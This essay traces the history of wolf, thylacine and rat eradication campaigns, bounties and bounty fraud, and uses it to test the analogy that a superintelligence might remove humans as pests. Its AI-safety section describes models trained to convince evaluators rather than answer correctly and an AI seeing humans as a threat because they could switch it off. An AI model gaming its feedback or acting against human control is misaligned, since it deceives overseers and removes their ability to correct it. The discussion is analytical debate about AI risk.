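# Human eradication of predators and pests, and its use as an analogy for superintelligence

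## What eradication means and why it is compared with AI

Eradication is the deliberate removal of every member of a species from a defined area. People have tried to eradicate wolves, tigers, rats, sparrows, mosquitoes and many other animals, usually because they killed people or livestock, ate crops or carried disease. More recently, people have also done so to protect rarer species that the animals were destroying. Governments ran most of the large campaigns. They paid a bounty for each animal killed (usually requiring a body part as proof), hired hunters, spread poison and sometimes mobilized whole villages to help.

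Writers on artificial intelligence use this history as an analogy. If a machine far more capable than people came to regard them as people regard wolves or rats, it might get rid of them, even without hating them. The analogy combines several claims that need separate evidence.

### The terms

Eradication means deliberately removing a whole population from a defined area. Edward I of England, who reigned from 1272 to 1307, ordered the extermination of every wolf in his kingdom. By the end of Henry VII's reign in 1509, England had no wolves, and nobody there has needed to kill one since.

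Control is continued killing or exclusion that keeps a species' numbers, or the damage it does, low without removing it. Alaska has run wolf-control programmes over about 9.4% of its land, in which permit holders shoot wolves, sometimes from aircraft. Wolf numbers fall temporarily, but the state has not permanently eliminated wolves from any area. North American wolf populations commonly lose 20 to 40% of their members in a year without shrinking, so even heavy killing can achieve only control.

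Extirpation is the disappearance of a species from one region while it survives elsewhere. A hunter killed Sweden's last wolf in 1966; the country then protected the species, and wolves came back. Pest managers call it reinvasion when animals return to a place where people had eradicated them. Extinction is disappearance everywhere. The grey wolf survives as a species, but the subspecies on Japan's islands of Hokkaido and Honshu are extinct. The last known Japanese wolf died in January 1905.

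Eradication and control are actions people take, while extirpation and extinction are outcomes that can occur without anyone intending them. When an activity with another aim, such as farming or building, wipes out a species, the result is a by-product extinction.

Professional definitions of eradication are stricter than everyday usage. Bomford and O'Brien (2020), in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, define it as the complete and permanent removal of all wild populations from an area by a time-limited campaign. They insist on the time limit because they regard a campaign with no end date as continuing control. Edward I's order doesn't meet this definition, since it took around two centuries to fulfil. The time limit matters to an agency that wants its spending to end one day, but it matters much less to the question of what people wanted to happen to the wolf.

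The two approaches also differ in cost. Eradication takes a large outlay at the start and, if it works, nothing afterwards, whereas control is a continuing expense. *Anticoagulant Rodenticides, Islands, and Animal Welfare Accountancy* likens rodent control to a sustainable harvest: some rats survive the poison or new ones move in, the population grows back, and the poisoning starts again. For the same reason, the New Zealand Department of Conservation's *Quantitative decision support for eradication* requires managers to prevent reinvasion while they remove the animals. A pest that returns may have to be eradicated again. Bomford and O'Brien cite a count of 27 "successful" insect eradications in California, 15 of which were of the same species, the oriental fruit fly.

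Other fields use the words differently. The plant-health definitions of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, reproduced in *Pest categorisation of the Ralstonia solanacearum species complex*, include eradication under "control". Disease specialists tend to say "eradication" only when a disease is ended worldwide, and "elimination" when it is ended in one region, so clearing rats from one island would be an elimination in their terms. *How absolute is zero?*, a history of malaria terminology, traces this distinction to a 1982 conference report.

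### A short chronology

The oldest known bounty reportedly comes from Solon of Athens, who in the sixth century BC offered five silver drachmas for a male wolf and one for a female. Charlemagne founded a corps of paid wolf hunters, the *luparii*, in ninth-century France. English colonists brought bounties to North America, where the Massachusetts Bay Colony passed its first in November 1630.

In the nineteenth century, governments and companies campaigned against predators across whole territories. In 1836 a land company in Tasmania began paying for dead thylacines, striped marsupial predators that farmers blamed for attacks on sheep. The colonial government added a bounty of £1 per adult in 1888, and the killing was a key factor in the animal's extinction. From the 1870s, Japan's Meiji government, which was promoting ranching, used bounties and poison to kill wolves. Hunters in British India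 may have killed as many as 100,000 wolves between 1871 and 1916. In the United States, bounty hunters and later government employees killed wolves, and the National Park Service had removed Yellowstone's packs by 1926. The Soviet campaign was larger still, with hunters killing an average of 50,000 wolves a year from 1950 to 1954.

By then state programmes were targeting smaller animals too. The Canadian province of Alberta has fought brown rats since the early 1950s, so successfully that only isolated rats turn up, usually aboard trucks or trains. In 1955 the World Health Organization set out to eradicate malaria, chiefly by spraying houses with the insecticide DDT. It attacked mosquitoes because they are the disease's vector, the animal that carries it from one host to another. In 1958 the Chinese government enlisted the population against four pests: rats, flies, mosquitoes and sparrows.

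Island campaigns have the best record of complete removal. *Anticoagulant Rodenticides, Islands, and Animal Welfare Accountancy* counts nearly 600 successful rodent eradications on islands since the 1950s. One of the larger ones cleared Norway rats from Campbell Island, which covers 11,000 hectares south of New Zealand. The Royal Society of New Zealand's *Challenges for pest management in NZ* dates that eradication to 2002. New Zealand has since set up a national programme to rid the whole country of brushtail possums, three species of rat and three mustelids (the family that includes stoats and weasels) by 2050, according to Manaaki Whenua – Landcare Research's *Analysis of the target pest species for Predator Free 2050*.

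The motive for eradication has changed over time. Solon and the Tasmanian graziers were protecting people's flocks, but the island programmes mostly protect native species, which rats and other introduced animals drive to extinction. So the "interest" behind an eradication can be something people value even when no money or human life is at stake.

### Three reasons for killing animals

People kill animals to use them, to use their habitat, or to remove a threat. These reasons have different implications for the animals that survive.

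People who use an animal have a motive to keep some alive. The wolf-pelt trade on the upper Missouri grew from 20 skins shipped in 1850 to 3,000 in 1853, and its traders would have lost their supply if the wolves had died out. People who want an animal's habitat don't mind if it survives elsewhere. Development on Hokkaido disrupted the wolves' surroundings, which would have harmed them even without a bounty. Only people removing a threat have a reason to kill the last animal, since a single fertile pair may be enough to restore the population and the damage it does.

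Real campaigns can combine these motives. Early in the twentieth century, the Russian government ordered its army to exterminate tigers around the Caspian Sea, both to open the land to farmers and to remove a danger to them. But when a pest is also useful, some people have a reason to keep it. Bomford and O'Brien point out that eradicating Australia's feral pigs would end a lucrative export trade in their meat, and they report a belief that recreational hunters had released goats in areas where others were trying to get rid of them.

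Campaigns against wolves for killing sheep, and against rats and disease-carrying mosquitoes, aim to remove a threat. They are the relevant evidence for the claim that an AI would treat people as pests. Whaling and rainforest clearing are evidence for other claims.

### Superintelligence and misaligned AI

IEEE's *Hyper intelligence* gives the common definition of a superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". This excludes a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else. More than 800 AI experts and public figures were worried enough to sign a statement calling for a halt to its development, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025).

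The worry is that such a system could be *misaligned*, meaning that its goals conflict with what its makers or humanity want. Great capability alone would not make it dangerous to its makers. Programmers train a modern AI rather than writing its goals line by line, and they cannot fully predict what it will learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways training can go wrong.

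Training can go wrong when it rewards an imperfect stand-in for the real aim. In one experiment, researchers trained AI systems on people's feedback about their answers. The systems became better at convincing those people that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Training can also go wrong when the system learns the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

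Neither experiment showed anything resembling malice. The fear is that a similar mismatch in a superintelligence would matter much more, because people could not correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen worries more about people using AI against other people.

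### The analogy as an argument

Comparisons with animals entered this debate largely in answer to the objection that an AI would have to be "evil" to threaten humanity. Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, had raised this objection and argued that no programmer would bother to build in vengeance or aggression. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, replied that people who build a suburb destroy the ant colonies under it because they have different goals and the bulldozers to pursue them, not because they hate ants. Cook (2026), in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, makes the same comparison for a general audience, using both ants and spiders.

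The ant example does answer Shermer, but its builders take the ants' habitat without seeing the ants as dangerous. The pest version is a different argument, and the computer scientist Hugo de Garis made an early statement of it in *The Artilect War*. He writes that opponents of superintelligent machines will fear that the machines may come to see people as "grossly inferior pests" and wipe them out. His phrase combines being inferior with being a pest. People put bounties on wolves because wolves ate sheep, not because wolves were inferior, since plenty of animals no cleverer than a wolf have lived unharmed beside people.

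Nate Soares, an AI researcher who expects a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, gives all three reasons in *But why would the AI kill us?*. An AI could use people and the rest of the living world as fuel and material. Soares quotes another researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else". An AI could also take their habitat, for instance by enclosing the Sun to collect its energy and leaving the Earth to freeze. And it could remove people as a threat, because after building one superintelligence they might build another that could seriously rival it. Soares treats the threat as an additional reason and thinks the demand for resources is enough by itself, so his main argument does not depend on the pest analogy. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that if an AI does not care about people and uses the world's resources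 for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect", which would be a by-product extinction.

Put as an argument, the pest analogy runs as follows.

1. Humans remove animals that threaten their interests.
2. Humans need no hatred to do this.
3. A superintelligence might see humans as a threat to its own interests.
4. Therefore a superintelligence might remove humans, and might do so without hating them.

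Historical evidence can test premise 1, especially its use of the word "remove". Bomford and O'Brien found that no campaign had eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate from any continent, despite many large attempts. The Pacific Invasives Initiative's *Invasive Species Management Options*, a guide for managers, recommends control where eradication is not feasible and allows for doing nothing where action would cost more than it saves. If people mostly end up controlling pests rather than eradicating them, the analogy points less towards human extinction than towards containment, in which the AI would leave people alive and monitor or restrict them.

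Premise 2 is also a historical claim, which has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that people *can* eradicate an animal without hatred. One good case is enough to show this, and a rat-poisoning operation on a remote island looks like one. Much more evidence is needed to show the stronger version, that safety and economic interest drove the campaigns in general and hatred played no real part. The thylacine is a possible counterexample, because public hostility to it was high when Tasmania was paying bounties for killing it.

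Historical records cannot settle premise 3, because it concerns what a future machine would want and what people could still do to it. The campaign group PauseAI defends the premise in *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, arguing that an AI cannot achieve its goals if someone switches it off, so it may conclude that humans threaten its existence. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) accepts that a real threat would be a reason to kill but doubts that humans would pose one. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) uses the ant analogy to suggest that a vastly superior mind might not fight people at all.

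The argument also assumes, though the numbered list leaves this out, that a superintelligence would respond to a threat roughly as humans have. The lesson from history may carry over to a machine if people killed pests for reasons that would move almost any powerful agent with something to protect, such as the harm of living alongside the animal and the low price of poison, but it carries over much less well if the killing depended on human peculiarities such as fear of the dark forest or a frontier politician's need for ranchers' votes.

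## How animals came to be judged threats

Premise 1 of the pest analogy concerns animals that threaten human interests. Governments rarely observed the threat themselves and relied on the people it had harmed. Usually a farmer lost livestock, someone counted or guessed the losses, an organized group took the number to the government, and the government accepted it as a reason to kill predators. Errors could enter at any step, and the number was more likely to be too high than too low, because farmers benefited from every predator killed while taxpayers often paid much of the cost.

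The evidence for eradication campaigns ranged from fairly good to very poor. Wolves in the American West did eat cattle, though probably fewer than ranchers believed. The thylacine in Tasmania may have killed very few sheep.

### Vernon Bailey's 1907 report on wolves

Vernon Bailey's *Wolves in Relation to Stock, Game, and the National Forest Reserves* (1907) assembled the federal government's evidence on wolf damage to western herds. Bailey was a naturalist at the Biological Survey, the part of the US Department of Agriculture that studied wild animals. His task was to find the best methods for "destroying these pests", as he put it in his introduction, rather than to find out whether wolves did enough harm to justify killing them. He gave the stockmen's "enormous losses" as the reason for the investigation.

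He printed these estimates of the damage, among others:

| Who made the estimate | Year | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| R. M. Allen, general manager of the Standard Cattle Company | 1896 | $1 million a year in Wyoming |
| Arthur Tisdall, writing from the Bell Ranch, New Mexico | 1897 | At least 500,000 animals a year across the western states and territories |
| Lieutenant E. L. Munson, Chouteau County, Montana | 1897 | About 15% lost in the county, to wolves and coyotes together |
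| J. B. Jennett, Stanford, Montana | 1898 | $3,000 of stock a year for each family of wolves |
| A. J. Bothwell, addressing the National Live Stock Association | 1899 | 10 to 20% of the herds' annual increase in central Wyoming |
| Victor Culberson, president of the G O S Cattle Company, New Mexico | 1906 | 10% of the cattle on his ranch |
| Bailey, on the Gila Forest Reserve, New Mexico | 1906 | About 100 cattle, worth $1,000, a year for each wolf |

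Only the last estimate is Bailey's own. He took the others from letters, a speech and the magazine *Recreation*. Allen and Culberson ran cattle companies, and Tisdall had ranching interests to protect. Tisdall based his estimate of half a million on "figures I have made", which Bailey did not reproduce.

Bailey based his estimate on at least four wolves that were crossing a mesa on the Gila reserve every few nights, "apparently killing stock on every round". From what he saw and what the ranchers told him, he supposed that each wolf killed a cow, yearling or calf every three days, or roughly a hundred a year. He valued them all as calves at $10 each, which put the yearly loss at about $1,000 per wolf. He called the estimate moderate and pointed out that it left out the wolves' growing pups. A newspaper item, *Damage Done by Wolves*, then repeated the $1,000 figure under the line "Ranchmen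 Suffer Heavily".

Bailey knew such figures were weak, and wrote that the actual number of cattle killed "can not be determined". Cattlemen found few carcasses fresh enough to show wolf marks, and a mountain lion or a cattle thief might have taken a missing calf. He still thought he had enough data for fairly reliable conclusions.

Counted losses were much smaller. Charles Budd lost eight yearlings and four colts from his Wyoming pasture within six weeks. Members of the local stockmen's association counted 30 dead cattle around Cora and Pinedale, in the upper Green River valley, between April and the end of June 1905. Bailey estimated that the valley had about 40 adult wolves. If each had killed at Bailey's New Mexico rate, they would have taken around 1,000 head in three months. Cora and Pinedale were only part of the valley, and the ranchers must have missed many carcasses, so the true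 toll was surely above 30. But it is hard to believe that they missed more than nine in ten.

Some of the evidence does support the ranchers. Wolves killed 31 of about 500 cattle, or 6%, while Culberson's men were gathering and selling them, which makes his figure of 10% for the whole ranch more plausible. Bailey also examined wolf droppings in about fifty places near Big Piney, Wyoming, and roughly nine times out of ten found mainly cattle or horse hair. But he reported that wolves rarely troubled herded sheep, and near one den he found no sign that they were eating elk, although fresh elk tracks were all around it and the nearest cattle were eight miles away.

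The wolves were doing real damage, which people had helped cause. Wolves on the plains had lived on buffalo. After the buffalo were gone, ranchers filled the same land with cattle, mostly unguarded, and the wolves ate the cattle instead.

The cattle companies wanted the report, and so did the Forest Service, which published it. The Service managed large reserves that ranchers might easily have suspected wolves were breeding in, and Bailey devoted a section to showing that most dens lay below the reserves' edge. The livestock industry hardly needed to lobby in Wyoming, because the governor, Bryant Brooks, was a rancher who had paid for 50 wolves killed on his own land in a single year.

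The livestock industry's role grew as the federal government took over more of the killing. A 1921 press release in the archive of the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service lists livestock organizations among the campaign's funders and cites stockmen's reports as evidence that the poisoning was working. The U.S. Department of Agriculture (1924) later answered critics who wanted the campaign stopped. It conceded that bobcats, lynxes and coyotes were partly beneficial because they ate rodents, but argued that stockmen and farmers would be hard to convince that restoring "the old balance of nature" would do any good. That was probably true, but it did not show that the killing was worthwhile.

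### The thylacine

Tasmanian sheep farmers had blamed the thylacine for their losses for decades before the colonial government offered its bounty in 1888. Haygarth's *James Grant turns tail, or Woolnorth tigers run rampant in the mind* describes an early case. James Grant had leased Woolnorth, a remote estate in the north-west, and complained in January 1858 that his flock had not grown in six years. By September he claimed to have lost "thousands of sheep" to thylacines. With his farm failing, Grant had an obvious reason to blame thylacines rather than his own management.

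Shepherds had a similar reason to blame thylacines. The journalist E. Richall Richardson toured the colony in 1877 and 1878 and interviewed many woolgrowers. Haygarth points out in *Theophilus Jones and the thylacine* that Richardson's 92 articles contain only one remark about thylacines killing sheep, and that it is a joke. Richardson wrote that when an owner inspected his flock and found sheep missing, the rule was "blame the tiger", much as a housemaid blames the cat for a broken sugar basin.

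By the time a second journalist, Theophilus Jones, made the same tour in 1883 to 1885, the wool industry had declined sharply. Jones described the thylacine as generally the biggest killer of sheep. He was also selling life assurance to support a large family, and the graziers he interviewed were among the people most able to buy it. In August 1884, while he was in the district, graziers at Buckland on the east coast formed the first "stock protection" association, which paid for dead thylacines out of local subscriptions. James Gray, a member of the colonial parliament, called for action the following year. John Lyne, a fellow member and woolgrower, then led the campaign for a government bounty. In 1887 the *Tasmanian Mail* mocked "Tiger Lyne" for seeing dreadful beasts by the hundred where other people did not.

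The bounty passed anyway, and the government paid it about 2,200 times before it ended in 1909. Hunters collected it by taking a carcass to a magistrate or warden, whether or not that animal had ever attacked a sheep. The bounty records are therefore evidence of how many thylacines people killed, not of sheep losses.

Robert Paddle, a comparative psychologist who wrote a history of the thylacine's extinction, concludes that the animal was a scapegoat. He argues that sheep companies lost money in the 1830s because they had chosen unsuitable land and employed incompetent managers, and because feral dogs were killing their stock. In the 1880s the price of wool fell and farms failed. The rural lobby then forced the bounty through parliament "against all available statistics on the state of sheep farming". Feral dogs probably did most of the killing, according to the National Museum of Australia's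 *Hunter poses with dead thylacine, 1869*. The University of Tasmania's *Natural Phenomenon* reports that some settlers admitted at the time that people were blaming thylacines for killings by dogs.

Biologists have studied the thylacine's skull to work out what it could kill. Earlier estimates of its bite force suggested that it could take large prey, but other analyses found the skull poorly suited to the strain of holding a large, struggling animal. A study that Vera Weisbecker and two colleagues published in August 2026 supports the second view. Smithsonian magazine's *The Tasmanian Tiger Was Branded a Livestock Killer* reports that they compared thylacine skulls from museums around the world with those of other carnivores. An average thylacine weighed about 17 kilograms, half as much as a wolf, and had a skull as big as a wolf's but with a long, slender snout. The researchers think that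 it snapped up small and medium-sized prey such as bandicoots, and that it probably could not have killed an adult sheep.

A lamb, however, is small prey, so the thylacine's skull does not rule out attacks on lambs. Weisbecker accepts that a desperate thylacine may sometimes have taken unguarded young animals. The historians' evidence about dogs and bad farming therefore matters more than the skull, but the two together leave little reason to think that the thylacine was ever a serious cause of the graziers' losses. Weisbecker suggests that the colonists saw an animal that looked like a wolf and assumed that it behaved like one.

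### Wolves and human deaths

Healthy wolves have attacked people, though many now believe they never did. In *The Wolf Threat in France*, the French historian Jean-Marc Moriceau (2014) documents attacks from the end of the Middle Ages onwards, using parish registers and other archives that he searched with the help of amateur genealogists across the country. By September 2010 he had found 5,379 victims. Rabid wolves had attacked 2,813 of them, and healthy wolves, hunting people as prey, had attacked the other 2,566. One victim was a girl of about seven, whom a wolf took from her doorway in Burgundy in October 1749. Her parish buried her head, one arm and her stomach.

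Moriceau's total averages about eleven victims a year in France over five centuries, but the attacks were concentrated in certain periods and places. They peaked in the 1690s, with another bad period at the end of the Wars of Religion a century earlier, and an outbreak could terrorize one district while the next had no attacks. Surviving registers are incomplete, so the real number must be higher. The University of Tartu's *140 Years Ago Wolves Still Ate People in Estonia* describes Ilmar Rootsi's research, which found man-eating wolves in Estonia well into the nineteenth century.

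The danger is far smaller today. In *Wolf attacks on humans* (2021), the ecologist John Linnell and colleagues reviewed attacks worldwide between 2002 and 2020. They found 489 victims, 26 of whom died. Rabid wolves attacked 380 of the victims. Two of the deaths were in North America and none were in Europe.

The French record only partly supports the idea that people are safe from wolves because earlier generations killed them. Attacks by healthy wolves had largely faded by the end of the eighteenth century, when France still had 10,000 to 15,000 wolves. The French did not wipe them out until much later, between 1882 and 1930. Attacks by rabid wolves continued into the 1880s, so the killing may have done more to reduce that danger.

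Politicians still describe wolves as a danger to people. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that wolf packs in some regions had become a real danger for livestock and "potentially also for humans". Scientists at EBD-CSIC, a Spanish state research institute, called the claim about humans fallacious. They pointed out that nobody had reported a fatal wolf attack in Europe this century, whereas dogs killed 45 people there in 2016 alone. The comparison shows that a government wanting to prevent deaths from animals would not begin with wolves, though it doesn't show that a wolf is safer to meet than a dog, because Europe has vastly more dogs than wolves.

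### Livestock losses today

Wolves still kill livestock, and officials now count the losses more carefully than Bailey could. In *The Situation of the Wolf (Canis lupus) in the European Union*, an analysis for the European Commission, Blanco and Sundseth (2023) estimated that about 20,300 wolves lived in the EU and killed at least 65,500 farm animals a year. About 73% of the animals killed were sheep and goats. Euronews (2024) calculated that wolves kill 0.065% of the EU's 60 million sheep each year.

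These numbers imply that a European wolf kills about three farm animals a year, compared with Bailey's figure of a hundred. The rates could differ because Bailey's wolves lived among unguarded cattle and ate far more beef than game, while many European wolves can hunt deer and encounter flocks protected by fences or dogs. The European count must also miss some kills. Even so, a thirtyfold difference is another reason to doubt that Bailey's wolves killed a cow every three days all year round.

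US cattle owners attribute only a small share of their losses to wolves. According to *Death Loss in U.S. Cattle and Calves* (2017), a survey by the US Department of Agriculture, about 3.88 million cattle and calves died from all causes in 2015. Owners attributed 10,150 of those deaths to wolves, or roughly one in 380. Coyotes accounted for about 144,000, and breathing problems killed around half a million calves.

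More than a century after Bailey's report, the survey still relied on what owners believed had killed their animals, so the official figure includes a good deal of guesswork. Owners in Arkansas, Colorado and Georgia blamed grizzly bears, which are not known to live in those states, and the USDA added a note that black bears were the likely culprits. It added no such note about wolves in Texas, which had no known wild population at the time. Texan owners blamed wolves for 5% of the adult cattle they had lost to predators, or about 600 animals. That is nearly 30% of the national figure for adult cattle killed by wolves.

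Predators as a whole are a much bigger problem for sheep farmers. According to the USDA (2025), they killed 4.1% of all sheep and lambs in Wyoming in 2024 and caused 62.2% of the deaths. A Wyoming sheep farmer who calls predators the main threat to the flock is right. But coyotes do most of the killing. Predators killed about 21,300 sheep and lambs in the state in 2023. Wolves killed about 100 of these, the same number as dogs, according to Wyoming Livestock Roundup's *USDA reports 2023 sheep and lamb loss* (2024).

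This does not prove that wolves were harmless in 1907. Wolves are scarce in most of the United States because earlier campaigns removed them, so they cannot do much damage nationally. The modern totals are a good guide to the threat wolves pose now, but not to what they would do if people had left them alone.

### Average losses and individual herds

Wolves can kill few livestock on average and still ruin some owners, because they live in particular places and return to particular herds. In 2015, American owners blamed wolves for 4.9% of the adult cattle killed by predators nationally, but for about a third in Idaho and Minnesota and none in most states.

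In the policy brief *The Real Cost of Coexistence*, Pam Lewison (2026) argues that current wolf policies are failing western ranchers. By her figures, a ranch that loses 2% of its calves loses about 4% of its income, or $5,000, while a ranch that loses 14% of its calves loses 34% of its income, or $42,000. Lewison is writing as an advocate, but it makes sense that income falls faster than the number of calves, since most of a ranch's costs stay the same however many calves it sells.

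Suppose a region has 1,000 ranches with 100 calves each, and wolves kill 14 calves on each of 20 ranches and none anywhere else. The region has lost 280 of its 100,000 calves, or 0.28%, which an official could reasonably call negligible. Yet on Lewison's figures, each of the 20 families has lost a third of its income. If they ask the government to kill the wolves on their land, their request is reasonable, because the regional average doesn't reflect how much they have lost.

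Counts of dead animals also leave out some of the harm. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, used field cameras, GPS collars, wolf droppings and cattle tail hair to study herds near wolves in California. According to Drovers' *One Wolf Can Cause Up To $162,000 in Losses*, they concluded that one wolf can cost ranchers up to $162,000 through slower growth and fewer pregnancies in their cattle. That figure is the top of a range rather than a typical cost, but even a fraction of it would far exceed the price of a few calves.

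However, concentrated losses justify less than ranchers have often demanded. They are a good reason to kill or exclude the wolves around the 20 ranches, or to compensate the owners, as several American states do, but not to remove wolves from the land around the other 980. A small rancher near Luna, New Mexico, said that wolves had killed 17 of his cattle in one summer. That may well have been a disaster for him, but Bailey's report used cases like this to support a campaign across the whole western range.

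The same concentration helps to explain why governments listen. People who have lost a third of their income will organize, but taxpayers who each pay a few cents toward a bounty, or who mildly prefer having wolves around, mostly won't. In November 2022 the European People's Party (von der Leyen's group in the European Parliament) and several allies warned that large carnivores were "threatening traditional farming", as the Green European Journal's *How Politics Is Killing Europe's Wolves* recounts. The next day, Parliament passed a resolution asking the Commission to consider weaker protection. The Commission's detailed analysis came afterwards, so the demand for killing preceded the study of the damage, as it had in 1907. In December 2023 the Commission proposed lowering the wolf's status from "strictly protected" to "protected", which would allow hunting. It was proposing to control wolves,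 though, and nobody in Brussels was proposing to eradicate them again.

### How often the threat was real

There seems to be no systematic count of how many eradication campaigns had good grounds, and the famous cases are not a fair sample, since historians like to write about mistakes. Still, threats seem rarely to have been invented outright. Rats do eat stored food, mosquitoes do carry malaria, and wolves killed thousands of French people and a great many cattle. Exaggeration seems common, and perhaps normal wherever the people who reported the damage also wanted the killing. In an extreme case, people helped exterminate the thylacine for damage done mostly by dogs and bad management. China's campaign against sparrows was a different kind of mistake, because sparrows did eat grain but also ate the insects that would have eaten more of it.

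Premise 1 therefore needs rewording. Humans remove animals they *believe* threaten their interests, if they can kill the animals themselves or get a government to do it. Being harmless did not protect the thylacine. People also tended to err toward seeing a threat, because a grazier lost almost nothing by wrongly blaming thylacines but could lose his herd by wrongly trusting wolves.

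## Bounties, government hunters and mass campaigns

Most governments that have decided an animal is a threat have offered bounties, hired salaried hunters, or called out the general public to kill it. The choice affects people's incentive to finish the job. A bounty hunter who kills the last wolf in a county loses his income there, whereas a salaried hunter is still paid and can move on to the next county. People in a mass campaign earn little or nothing whether or not they finish the job, so the organizers need another way to recruit them and keep them involved.

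### Bounties in England and early America

In 1532 the English Parliament ordered townships to destroy crows, rooks and jackdaws, which ate grain. The Act relied mainly on punishment, and a township that failed to comply faced a fine of 20 shillings, half of which went to the informant. Landholders also paid catchers twopence for every dozen birds. The manor courts that enforced the Act sometimes fined townships only one shilling. In places with more pasture than grain, paying that fine may have been cheaper than buying a net.

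In 1566 Parliament relied more on rewards. An Act let churchwardens, who managed each parish's money, tax local landholders and pay for the heads of a long list of animals. Three rats or twelve mice earned a penny, a hedgehog twopence, and a fox or badger twelvepence, which was two or three days' wages for a labourer. The Act was supposed to preserve grain, but the list included kingfishers and otters, as well as stoats, polecats and foxes, which eat the rodents that eat grain. Parishes had to burn the heads or cut them up, presumably so that nobody could claim payment twice for the same head.

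Churchwardens did not have to take part, and the payments alone did not always produce much killing. Between 1569 and 1575 the Shropshire parish of Worfield paid for only 42 animals. Commissioners in the nearby town of Bridgnorth then fined the parish more than £1 10s for failing to control its vermin. Over the next two years the parishioners brought in dozens of moles, rats and crows, along with foxes and hedgehogs. By 1579 they had stopped, and the churchwardens paid for no animals that year or the next. Parliament did not repeal the Act until 1861, and foxes, badgers and moles are still common in England.

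Massachusetts colonists set their first bounties on wolves. *Property in Wolves* (Whiteley, 2023), a legal history of American bounties, gives the colony's early rate as one penny per wolf. Virginia followed in about 1632 and paid its bounties in tobacco for more than 150 years.

Settlers took the bounty system west. In 1843, those in Oregon's Willamette Valley formed the Oregon Wolf Association, which offered $5 for a mountain lion, $3 for a wolf, $2 for a bear, $1.50 for a lynx and 50 cents for a coyote (Binus 2005). Indians received half the rate for whites, so the association gave the weakest incentive to people who had hunted the valley long before the settlers arrived. The rates also affected which animals were worth hunting, since a hunter who could catch seven coyotes in the time it took to catch one wolf would earn more from the coyotes.

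### Cost and fraud

In *Extermination of Noxious Animals by Bounties* (1896), T. S. Palmer of the Biological Survey assessed what American bounties had achieved. The Survey did not yet employ anyone to kill animals. Palmer found that legislatures had passed more than 300 bounty laws, and he estimated that states and counties had spent over $3 million on them in 25 years. He argued that a bounty could exterminate a species only if it covered nearly all of the animal's range and paid the same rate everywhere. It also had to be high enough to attract hunters, cost less than the damage the animal caused, and be reasonably safe from fraud. He did not find a bounty that met all these conditions.

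Bounty rates were difficult to set. Montana's 1879 bounty was so low that nobody appears to have claimed it in four years. In 1887 the state offered a bounty on prairie dogs and ground squirrels, and hunters used up the fund within six months by turning in about 900,000 animals. Palmer thought even this had probably done little to reduce their number in the state.

A generous bounty also attracted scalps from elsewhere. California paid $5 for a coyote scalp while neighbouring Nevada paid 50 cents. Nevada reported few dead coyotes, while people brought California's officials thousands of scalps, many from other states and some from Mexico. California spent $187,483 before it stopped paying. Palmer believed the state's coyotes had since become more numerous.

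People cheated in other ways that Palmer recorded:

- They passed off the skins of dogs as those of wolves or coyotes.
- Where one county paid for heads and the next for tails, they claimed twice for the same animal.
- They took the eggs of hawks and owls, hatched them under hens and collected the bounty on the chicks.
- In Iowa, by one report, raising coyotes for the bounty paid better than raising sheep.

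Officials tried to prevent bounty fraud. One North Dakota county asked for the heads of ground squirrels, then the tails, then all four feet, before it gave up on the bounty. British Columbia had more success by paying only for wolves and a few other large animals and having a museum curator examine every skull. This would not have worked for ground squirrels, because a curator could examine a few hundred skulls but not a million.

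Bounties also wasted money through honest mistakes. Pennsylvania spent about $90,000 on dead hawks and owls in a year and a half, and some county officials accepted the heads of partridges, cuckoos and domestic fowl. C. Hart Merriam, the head of the Biological Survey, estimated that the birds of prey would have taken $1,875 worth of poultry in that time. He also estimated that each would have eaten at least 1,000 mice a year and that a mouse did two cents' worth of damage, which meant that killing the birds had allowed nearly $3.9 million in mouse damage. The two-cent figure was a guess, but even if Merriam overvalued the birds a hundredfold, killing them left farmers worse off.

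Legislators kept passing bounty laws anyway. Palmer noticed that the most urgent demands in the West came from the owners of immense herds on government land, who wanted the county or state to pay to protect their animals. Whiteley treats three centuries of bounties as a subsidy to livestock farming. Montana's legislators recognized the problem in 1895 and put a special tax on horses, cattle and sheep to help pay for the state's bounties.

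### The Hanoi rat bounty

The best-known bounty fraud took place in 1902 in Hanoi, then under French rule. The historian Michael Vann came across the records in a French archive, in a file on the destruction of animals in the city. He tells the story in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, an interview with Ivan Franceschini.

The French had built modern sewers under their part of the city, and brown rats arriving on ships and trains from China colonized them. Some climbed up the pipes and out of the toilets. Researchers had recently learned that rat fleas spread plague, which was then moving through southern China, so public health officials had good reason to worry. They told the city's Vietnamese sewer workers to hunt the rats, and the workers went on strike. In April the city offered the public a few cents for each rat.

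In another interview, Vann explains that officials asked only for the tails because they didn't want thousands of rotting carcasses delivered to city hall (Gilbert, 2018, *Interview with Michael G. Vann*). The daily count rose from a few hundred to between 7,000 and 14,000, and on one day it passed 20,000. After about three months, the authorities discovered live rats without tails on the outskirts of the city. Villagers were cutting off the tails and letting the rats go so they would breed. Some had set up rat farms, and smugglers were bringing in rats from all over northern Vietnam.

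The villagers understood better than the officials that a dead rat earned one payment, while a live female without a tail could bear many litters, each with more tails to turn in. Nobody knows what share of the tails came from farmed rats, so we can't tell from the city's high daily totals whether the sewers held fewer rats in July than in April.

Similarly, some wolf hunters on the American plains killed the pups in a den but spared the mother, so that she would have another litter for them to kill the following year.

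### Why bounties fail near the end

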